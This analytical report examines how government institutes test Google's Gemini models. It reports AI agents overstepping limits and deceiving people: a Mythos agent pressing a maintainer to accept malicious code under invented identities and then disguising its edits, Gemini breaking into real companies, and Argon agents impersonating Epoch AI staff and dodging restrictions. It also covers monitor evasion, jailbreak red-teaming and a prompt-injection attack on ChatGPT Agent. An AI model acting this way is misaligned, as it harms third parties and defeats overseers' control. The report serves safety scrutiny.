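According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI came across misaligned behaviour in July 2026 while comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. Staff ran seven models through a hacking challenge, 122 runs in all, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. On 28 July a security alert showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

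In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When people challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

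The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone, but also none to avoid deception or limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to behave this way, but some agents did so even when they had the information they needed. UK AISI could not establish when the Mythos agent recognised that its targets were real.

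Misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense depends on what the system knew, so that uncertainty affects whether the incident counts. An agent that takes real people for characters in an exercise is closer to being mistaken than misaligned. Hiding its tracks after being challenged suggests the agent knew at least that someone would object, but an agent might also do that as part of a hacking exercise.

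The incident report does not name the other five models, so Gemini may or may not have been among them. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, which leaves 44 for the other five, or about nine each. If Gemini took part, it took no unsanctioned action, but nine runs without any would be compatible with a true rate of unsanctioned action as high as 28 per cent. The incident therefore offers no real reassurance about Gemini.

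The named models are also hard to compare. Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine Mythos runs, about one in five, and in only one GPT run. But one Mythos agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, so the runs influenced each other.

The incident still shows that a government's hacking tests can uncover misaligned behaviour that nobody set out to test for. A multiple-choice test could not have done so. The agents had a difficult goal, many steps to take and contact with the outside world, and staff then read the records of what they did. If Google lets UK AISI run Gemini this way for cyber tests, the institute will also have a chance to find misalignment.

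AISI warned that harm may come from capable agents used for internal research or by people with privileged access, as well as from misuse of public products. Google's internal use of Argon shows the same gap in pre-release testing.

### Gemini breaks into three companies

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a pre-deployment test by Irregular, a private security firm that tests models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had learned of it. Google did not identify the model but said it was not its latest.

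In the test described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model played an assistant to a malicious employee who wanted data from a company's protected database. Irregular's engineers gave the model an invented company name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The name happened to match a real website that the engineers had overlooked, and the test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they targeted the real site.

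In one of Gemini's three cases, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details left in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. Google said Gemini stopped each time once it had identified the systems as real.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not consider the incident misalignment because the model stopped when it understood what it was doing. This is consistent with the company's published definition. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had believed the sites were part of the test. By her account, the incident was what Google DeepMind calls a mistake, and the ordinary engineering that should prevent mistakes failed.

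If Google's account is accurate, the fact that Gemini stopped is also mildly encouraging evidence about its alignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's Claude, which did not stop after it realised that the companies were real. But three cases are very few, and a model that stopped only 37 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of stopping in all three. Irregular, which has a reason to direct attention away from its own set-up, thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about hacking ability, but it does not explain why some models stopped and others went on.

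In this incident, Gemini behaved worse because it mistook real companies for part of a test in which its task was to break in. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. But a model that often suspects it is being tested could also mistake a customer's live system for a test.

Such behaviour can also go unnoticed for months. Gemini entered the companies' systems in May, and Irregular notified the developers in late July. The firm says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that normal monitoring tools are of little help because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that rare even once, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to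 complete an evaluation. UK AISI saw unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, which suggests that the design of a test can matter far more than the number of runs.

Google told The Wall Street Journal that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused the affected companies no harm. This is hard to reconcile with its stated concern about misalignment. Other developers and governments could have learned from a case in which a model failed to distinguish a test from reality, and publishing it would have embarrassed Google somewhat but done it little other harm. UK AISI also found no real harm in its own incident, yet published a detailed account within about a week. Anthropic published its cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Google did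 notify the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, but without the newspaper's report the public might not have learned that Gemini was involved.

### When the test is the hazard

These incidents also show that testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. To measure what a model can do for an attacker, testers remove its filters, give it tools and tell it to break into something. This makes the system more dangerous than the one the public will use, and the testers rely on the test environment to contain it.

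In both cases the safeguards around the test were weak. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also did not monitor the evaluation as it ran. A source told Axios that developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to OpenAI, its models in Irregular's tests had been told they had no internet access, which would have given them more reason to treat anything they reached as simulated.

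Both testers have since tightened their controls. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. UK AISI now requires staff to justify such access and is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detecting incidents afterwards will not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

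The stricter controls cut off the internet, which real attackers use, and Irregular argues that tests without it lose some realism. A sealed test may therefore understate what Gemini could do for a hacker, and may also look more artificial to the model. Testers can build copies of parts of the internet, but that takes time and money that a short test before release may not allow.

### Argon under pressure after its release

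In October a private firm, Trajectory Labs, produced evidence about Argon that would have been useful before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the firm told Argon agents to find nonexistent official answers to mathematics problems, and never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began to probe the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Some pretended to be Epoch AI employees, and some kept looking for ways around each new restriction.

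The firm had not asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. The behaviour occurred with the normal protections in Google's API in place, as TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes. But Epoch AI did not independently verify which model was involved, and Trajectory Labs admitted serious faults in its procedures, including not getting Epoch AI's consent first. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

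Google had reported that Argon was less prone than earlier models to overreach, which includes continuing with impossible tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may give up more readily under ordinary instructions and still behave badly when a user orders it never to stop. Trajectory Labs deliberately applied more pressure than most users would, although some customers will write instructions like these.

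GeekWeek dates Argon's launch to 13 October, a week before the first incident. Two months earlier, UK AISI had warned that near-impossible tasks seemed to push agents beyond their limits. An institute with access to Argon in September could have run a similar test in a sealed environment and told Google the result before the launch. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI did so. Trajectory Labs needed no special agreement with Google to run its experiment, so the main advantage of government access here would have been an earlier warning.

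### Joint research on reading a model's reasoning

Google DeepMind and UK AISI also do research that could improve later tests for misalignment. Their main shared subject is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another model, reads this text and flags signs of a harmful plan. This could help testers detect evaluation awareness, because the reasoning may mention that the model could be in a test even when its actions look normal.

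The work began before the December 2025 memorandum. Isaac and Larter cite a 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and a collaboration on the subject with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The paper's subtitle calls the method a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because a developer could easily destroy it by penalising a model in training whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning. The model may then learn to write harmless reasoning and carry on with the same plan.

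Google says it avoids training Argon directly against its monitors for this reason, and it has asked the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning readable. It calls reasoning monitors one of its most effective techniques. Even with this precaution, Zvi reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Monitoring may therefore work best for complicated plans that the model cannot carry out without writing down its reasoning.

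This research is better evidence than the weapons tests that Google is concerned about misalignment. Governments would ask any developer for weapons tests, but Google chose to work with UK AISI on a problem that its own researchers consider central. The research also has little immediate commercial value, apart from helping Google supervise its own agents. But the commitment is small. The partners gave no date for results when they announced the memorandum, and general research on monitoring does not require Google to let UK AISI read the full reasoning of each new model before release.

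The partners' announcements also differ on what they will study. Both list the monitoring of reasoning and AI's effects on the economy, but only Google DeepMind lists "socioaffective misalignment", by which it means a model follows its instructions but acts against people's wellbeing. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it might be an example. UK AISI calls its two areas "initial", so it may have planned to add the third later. Despite its name, socioaffective misalignment has little to do with a system that evades human control. Of the three areas, only the monitoring of reasoning directly addresses that danger.

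### Mistakes and structural risks

Tests of a single model can reveal little about the other two kinds of harm in Google DeepMind's taxonomy, mistakes and structural risks. How serious a mistake is depends on where someone uses the model. The same wrong answer may be harmless in a chat and disastrous in a power grid's control room, and an institute cannot simulate every workplace where Gemini might run. A model could also pass every test and still contribute to structural risks, which no single system causes.

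Google's framework has the same gap. Barrett and colleagues point out that it does not cover mistakes, structural risks or combinations of misuse and misalignment. The institutes therefore leave out little in these areas that Google assesses under the framework. The joint work on economic effects comes closest to addressing a structural risk. Researchers plan to simulate real-world tasks and have experts score them, partly to predict AI's long-term effects on jobs. Those predictions could help a government prepare, but Google could not use them to determine whether a particular Gemini model was safe to release.

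## Whether a test result can delay or change a release

Google alone decides whether to release a Gemini model. The British and American institutes can tell the company what they found and warn their own governments, but neither has a veto. A bad result can therefore affect a release only if Google acts on it or a government pressures the company by other means. Such pressure became more plausible in 2026, when the US government set up a review process for new models and made Anthropic suspend access to some already on the market.

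### How Google decides

The Frontier Safety Framework describes Google DeepMind's internal procedure. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google's staff assess how close it is to each critical capability level (CCL). If they conclude that it has reached neither a CCL nor one of the lower tracked levels, the framework treats the risk as acceptable. A government finding could change this first judgement. For example, if UK AISI got a model to complete an attack that Google's own testers had failed to get it to complete, Google's staff would have reason to think the model had reached the cyberattack level.

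The framework lists external evaluations among the evidence that staff review "as appropriate", together with data from monitoring after release. It does not specify how much weight staff should give a government's test result, or require them to explain why they disagree with it.

If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for misuse, staff strengthen its safeguards and write a safety case. An "appropriate governance function" then has to accept the remaining risk before Google can release the model to outsiders. After the release, staff may revise the safety case based on incidents and other monitoring, and they send material changes back to the governance function.

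The company also has to protect the model's weights. It can apply the framework's recommended security level, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders, or decide that its existing protection is adequate.

An institute could help with most of this, for example by finding a jailbreak while staff are still working on the safeguards. But the framework doesn't identify the people who make the decision. Google describes its governance in a single paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures" but no committee or job title. An institute can't tell from this who would read its report, or whether someone responsible for safety could overrule someone responsible for the product.

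Google can still release a model that has reached a CCL if it decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other companies' public models can already do.

Google defines its misuse levels by comparing a model with a world without generative AI, but when it decides on a release, it may compare the model with its rivals' products. That second comparison could reduce the effect of a government's finding on the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with a rival's poorly protected model, and that releasing Gemini would raise the total to 102. A government that tested Gemini could correctly report that it helps with such attacks. Google could accept the finding and still release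 the model, because the release would add only two attacks a year.

This rule is sensible because withholding Gemini would protect few people while the rival's model remained available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

Google also has a lot of discretion over what it tells governments. If it concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the authorities, such as test results and its plans for reducing the risk. This doesn't cover a model whose risks Google believes it has already mitigated. An institute that might disagree about the safeguards would have to learn about the model in some other way.

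A finding about misuse would not restrict Google's own use of a model, because the framework requires misuse safeguards only for external releases. For misalignment and the automation of AI research, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure. An institute could therefore affect how Google uses a Gemini model internally by finding that the model can evade oversight, if Google shared it early enough. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier announced safety case reviews for "large-scale" internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The new criterion, "high-risk", may cover a small, sensitive project but not a large, routine one.

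The blogger thezvi sees an industry trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which staff run many tests and then form an overall view. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that only wants to look safe. The three major laboratories' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Google could address this complaint by publicly adopting a rule, for example that it will not release a model until an institute has confirmed that any serious flaw the institute reported is fixed. Outsiders could then check whether Google had followed the rule.

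### Flaws that OpenAI fixed after government tests

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) documents government testers' successes with the company's products, describing what each institute found and what OpenAI did about it.

CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The team at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions for the AI agent to follow, and the combination succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

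OpenAI had already released the product by then. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version customers were using. The test quickly improved the product but did not protect its first users.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, about two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent and three months before it released GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue their work.

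UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the classifiers that detect harmful content. In some configurations UK AISI tested, people had been able to get malicious content in or out without triggering any moderation.

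According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account first. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but it also admitted specific weaknesses in its own products, which makes its claims more believable.

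The account does not show that a government delayed a release. OpenAI launched both products during the work and does not mention postponing either. A company's own tests can have a bigger effect. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. A Digital Trends headline attributed the decision to a model that "couldn't be trusted to play by the rules".

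Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro contain no comparable account, and they don't name the testers, so a reader could not trace any fix to a government. UK AISI may well have helped improve Gemini since 2023, but Google can't be credited for this until it publishes an example. OpenAI's account shows that a company can publish one without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

### Executive Order 14409

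President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had put off signing an earlier version less than two weeks before. WCBI's *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that he did so because he thought it would get in the way of the American lead over China. That version asked for 90 days of government access to new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an even earlier draft would have made access compulsory. The final order asks for up to 30 days and lets developers choose whether to give access.

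The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* explains that participating developers work with the government to determine whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer opens it to government agencies before other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies also help choose those partners.

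The order gives the NSA no veto over releases. A covered model is one that the government would like to see early, and its developer remains free to release it. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This rules out the "FDA for AI" to which some officials had compared their plans, a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they are sold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order's cyber provisions as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

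Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. The benchmark covers only cyberattack, so a model that was dangerous in biology or good at evading oversight, but mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered model. CAISI could still examine the biological risks under its own agreement with Google.

The review could delay a release even if the testers found nothing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their timetables should allow for 30 days of government access. That is longer than Google took between its Flash updates in the summer of 2026. But if developers plan for the review from the start, they are more likely to receive any findings while they can still use them.

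### A framework that the public cannot read

The order required the agencies to design a detailed framework by 1 August. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, published on 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details. The White House briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting and that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way. If so, the order may have changed less for Google than its publicity suggested, because the company had already agreed in May to testing by CAISI.

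The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive" but did not name anything the review had changed.

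The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, but less obvious reasons to hide the procedure. The public can't tell how long reviews take, what happens when officials find a serious problem, or whether they ask companies to hold a model back. The order gives officials no power to require this, but the framework might contain a request that few companies would refuse.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right also wanted it published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Google benefits because it can prepare for rules that smaller competitors have not seen.

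Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, because these centres have security clearance and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would keep the final decision. This would make the government's findings more reliable, but Google could still ignore them.

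### Washington makes Anthropic suspend its models

In June 2026 the US government "briefly forced" Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which the company had already released to the public, according to an AFP report in The Standard. AFP does not give the day or the legal basis, and it does not connect the decision to a test. The episode suggests that the government can stop a model if it is determined enough, but it is poor evidence that a test result can do so.

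This is compatible with the executive order. The clause against licensing limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and does not take away their powers under other laws. A developer can decline the voluntary review, but the government might still intervene.

Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to remove the label. The Indian Express presents the label as the culmination of a dispute over releasing Mythos. Tom's Hardware dates the label to shortly before the Mythos preview came out, in which case the release cannot have been the original cause. Either way, other companies could see how a conflict with Washington might hurt them.

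Lawyers also noticed the pressure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including a government-managed review period. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* goes further, saying that participation may be close to mandatory in practice because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

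The Indian Express writes that Google was keen to avoid a similar standoff, which makes its participation in American tests even weaker evidence of concern about safety. Google's cooperation with UK AISI since 2023 is better evidence of such concern, because Britain had no comparable leverage over the company.

Political pressure is also an unreliable way to make companies act on test results. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A favoured company might also release a dangerous model without consequence. For safety decisions to depend on test results, a government would need to publish its criteria and state what happens when a model fails them.

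In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a proposal that would go partway towards letting test results delay or change a release. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, he wants a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The body would evaluate the most capable models and have developers address vulnerabilities before and after release. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the race towards superhuman AI, objected that Hassabis had "no plan for what to do" once the body found that a model was dangerous. This objection applies equally to the arrangements Google has already joined.

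### Gemini 4 Argon from announcement to release

Argon is the first Gemini model known to have gone through the new American process. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and initially offered it to vetted security specialists in its Fairwind programme. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to give access next to paying programmers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, and then to everyone else.

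The company said it would gather feedback from early testers and work on Argon's guardrails before a general release "as soon as possible". Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas where Google wanted stronger safeguards: misuse, hidden instructions planted by attackers, misalignment, and the sealed environments where it tests models.

On 12 October the British minister confirmed that UK AISI was testing Argon. On 13 October Google published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). GeekWeek reports that Argon launched the same day, though this may have been only the first stage of the wider release. The vetted specialists therefore had the model about 13 days before other customers.

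In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, also from October 2026, Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" the cyber and biological CCLs, but that it considered the model safe to use with the safeguards it had added.

The word "approaching" matters because the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a CCL. If a model may only be close to one, staff have to assess how close it is and draw up a response plan. No heading in the report's chapters on weapons, cyberattack and misuse safeguards mentions a safety case, though Google may have included one under another title. An institute that believed Argon had already reached the cyberattack level could have argued that a safety case was required, but it is not publicly known whether one did.

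### What government testing may have changed

Google had its own reasons for restricting Argon at first, as its tests had shown a large increase in dangerous abilities. Its framework allows a small release to trusted testers before the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. The restricted release also gave security specialists time to repair software before criminals had a similar tool. Google says early testers found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, which exposed sensitive personal information and which other advanced models had missed.

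Google also had Anthropic's example to follow. In April, two months before the executive order, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. AFP noted that Google's launch mirrored this approach. A cautious company in Google's position would probably have restricted Argon even if no government had asked to see it.

Google writes that it introduced the safeguards "in response to these capability changes", which it had measured in its own evaluations. Outside testers may have found weaknesses that Google then fixed, but Google does not credit a government with any particular change in its summary.

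Government testing is most likely to have affected the timing. Google's own statement is weaker than Digital Trends' report that the wider release had to wait for US agencies. Google describes the government process and the expansion of access as happening at the same time, and does not promise to wait for the government's conclusions.

The dates do not show how long the government had Argon before the first trusted partners did. Under the order, a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before those partners get it. If the government had Argon for the full 30 days, its access began around 31 August. If Google handed the model over only when it announced it, the government had about 13 days before the launch date GeekWeek gives, and the security specialists did not have to wait for the government. Google has not said which of these is closer to the truth, or whether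 the NSA designated Argon a covered model.

So the review may have delayed Argon by several weeks, by a few days or not at all. Google could clear this up without revealing secrets by publishing the dates when each institute received the model and reported back, and the number of changes Google made as a result.

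## Whether the institutes have the money, independence and access to test well

Even if Google hands over a new Gemini model weeks before release with its safeguards off, testers short of money, staff or time may miss what it can do. Google could still truthfully announce that a government had tested the model. The value of Google's support therefore depends partly on the two institutes, and 2026 was a much harder year for the American one.

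A tester with little money will tend to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model. Evaluations usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task. When UK AISI staff raised those caps, the agents' measured abilities changed, and so did the apparent speed of progress. In a study with the security firm Irregular, they found that recent models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget.

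Testing well also takes staff time. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a score means little until someone has read how the model got it. Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that even when the task is as simple as booking a flight, a tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right one won't see a serious mistake it made on the way.

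### An eightfold gap in funding

CAISI, the American institute, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That puts UK AISI's budget at around $80 million a year. The AP does not name a budget document as its source, so the ratio is worth checking against other figures.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, also gives about $10 million for the American institute. It reports £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding for UK AISI but doesn't state the period. At $80 million a year, that sum would last six years, so the two reports agree if it covers roughly 2023 to 2029. If it covered only the institute's first three years, UK AISI's funding would be about $160 million a year, sixteen times the American institute's.

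Official statements support the general picture but do not confirm the ratio. In February 2026 UK AISI announced that the Alignment Project, its fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, had reached £27 million (about $36 million). That is more than three years of CAISI's budget, though partners contributed some of it. A year earlier, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle claimed at the Munich Security Conference that Britain had built the world's largest government team for understanding AI's capabilities and risks.

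The AI Security Institute's team has grown quickly. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and roughly 100 employees two years later. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Its $80 million budget is about $800,000 per employee, far more than government salaries, so much of the money presumably goes to computing, outside experts and grants.

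The Associated Press calls CAISI, the American institute, "tiny" but gives no headcount. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

None of these reports compares the institutes' computing power. Developers usually run closed models such as Gemini on their own machines, so testers need less hardware but may face a large bill for using the models. Google could waive the bill, but it would then also decide how thorough the test could be.

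CAISI has nevertheless done a lot with its money, carrying out more than 40 evaluations. That figure is not directly comparable with UK AISI's count of 30 or more systems, because one system can go through several evaluations.

The US government can also bring more to a test than CAISI's budget suggests, because CAISI can call on other departments and the NSA separately assesses models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409. Gemini's American testers may have more expertise in cyberattacks to draw on than its British testers.

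Industry partners can also help an institute do more testing on a small budget. Scale AI's chemistry test, published in October 2026, came out of a research agreement with the American institute. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject, and Scale worked with the institute on the test and ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. They usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

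This work is useful, and the institute might not have managed it alone. But the agreement dates from February 2025, so the first benchmark took about 20 months. In that time Google went from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million, implied by the Associated Press's ratio | About $10 million |
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | "Tiny"; no headcount reported |
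| Tests | More than 30 systems, late 2023 to late 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Secret expertise | Works with Britain's national security agencies | Can consult the defence and energy departments and intelligence agencies |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication in late 2026 | Reports on named models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Own reports stopped; one benchmark through Scale AI |

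### Testers who can only ask

Neither institute can order Google to hand over a model, answer questions about it or explain how its staff use it. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she questioned whether voluntary commitments were still enough and asked whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also asked how confident ministers were that developers' own pre-deployment tests were robust.

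Without legal powers, the institutes get only as much access as each developer chooses to give. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), calls for independent evaluators to get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Google's testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro got less than this, because their version still had its refusal training. OpenAI came closer to this standard with the access it gave UK AISI during their work on biological safeguards.

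UK AISI has the technical skill to test more deeply. In July 2026 it described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use. Google relies on such monitors to control Argon, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not say whether Google had given UK AISI access to them or which version of the model the institute had.

### The American institute loses its director and its voice

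The American institute has had no permanent director since its second appointee of the year, Chris Fall, resigned. The Associated Press reported in November that the head of NIST, the institute's parent body, is also the institute's acting director.

In August Congress questioned the halt in the American institute's reports, though some test results were still published during it. UK AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in late July, and Scale's chemistry test followed in October. But neither publication included the American institute's findings on an unreleased American model, which is the information that matters for Gemini.

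The institute then got a new name, and two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but in a statement it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

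Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who can make policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, thinks the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter that officials handle in secret. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

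Others told the news agency that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence, and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, since an institute with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence to lose. The government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June also showed how much effect a decision in Washington can have. A warning about Gemini that reached the president's staff might have more effect than one that stayed in the Commerce Department.

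The extra money has not arrived so far. An Associated Press report of 30 November, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, still put the institute's allocation at about $10 million a year. That was only three weeks after the White House arrangement was disclosed, so the argument about funding may yet prove right. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which could get the company a better tester at little expense to itself.

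More money would not remove the critics' worry, though. The institute no longer publishes its findings, so the public could not tell if officials softened one about a company they liked. Google did not create this problem, but the lack of published findings limits what a reader can conclude from the statement that the US government tested Argon.

### UK AISI is also close to its government

UK AISI is part of the British government, so it isn't independent of politicians either. When Kyle announced its new name in 2025, he also listed things the institute was not doing, including looking into freedom of speech. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026.

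The institute still says things in public that are awkward for the industry. At the end of November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The warning covers all developers' techniques, including Google's.

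But the institute published the letter because Prime Minister Burnham had asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI, and the letter helped his case. So the institute can say unwelcome things to companies when ministers want it to, but it is unclear what it would do if ministers wanted it to stay quiet.

The institute also depends on the companies for access to their models, and a company that disliked a published finding could stop sharing them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. It has also hired from the laboratories it tests, and reported in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. Their knowledge of how such a laboratory works is useful for testing, but they may find it harder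 to be strict with former colleagues.

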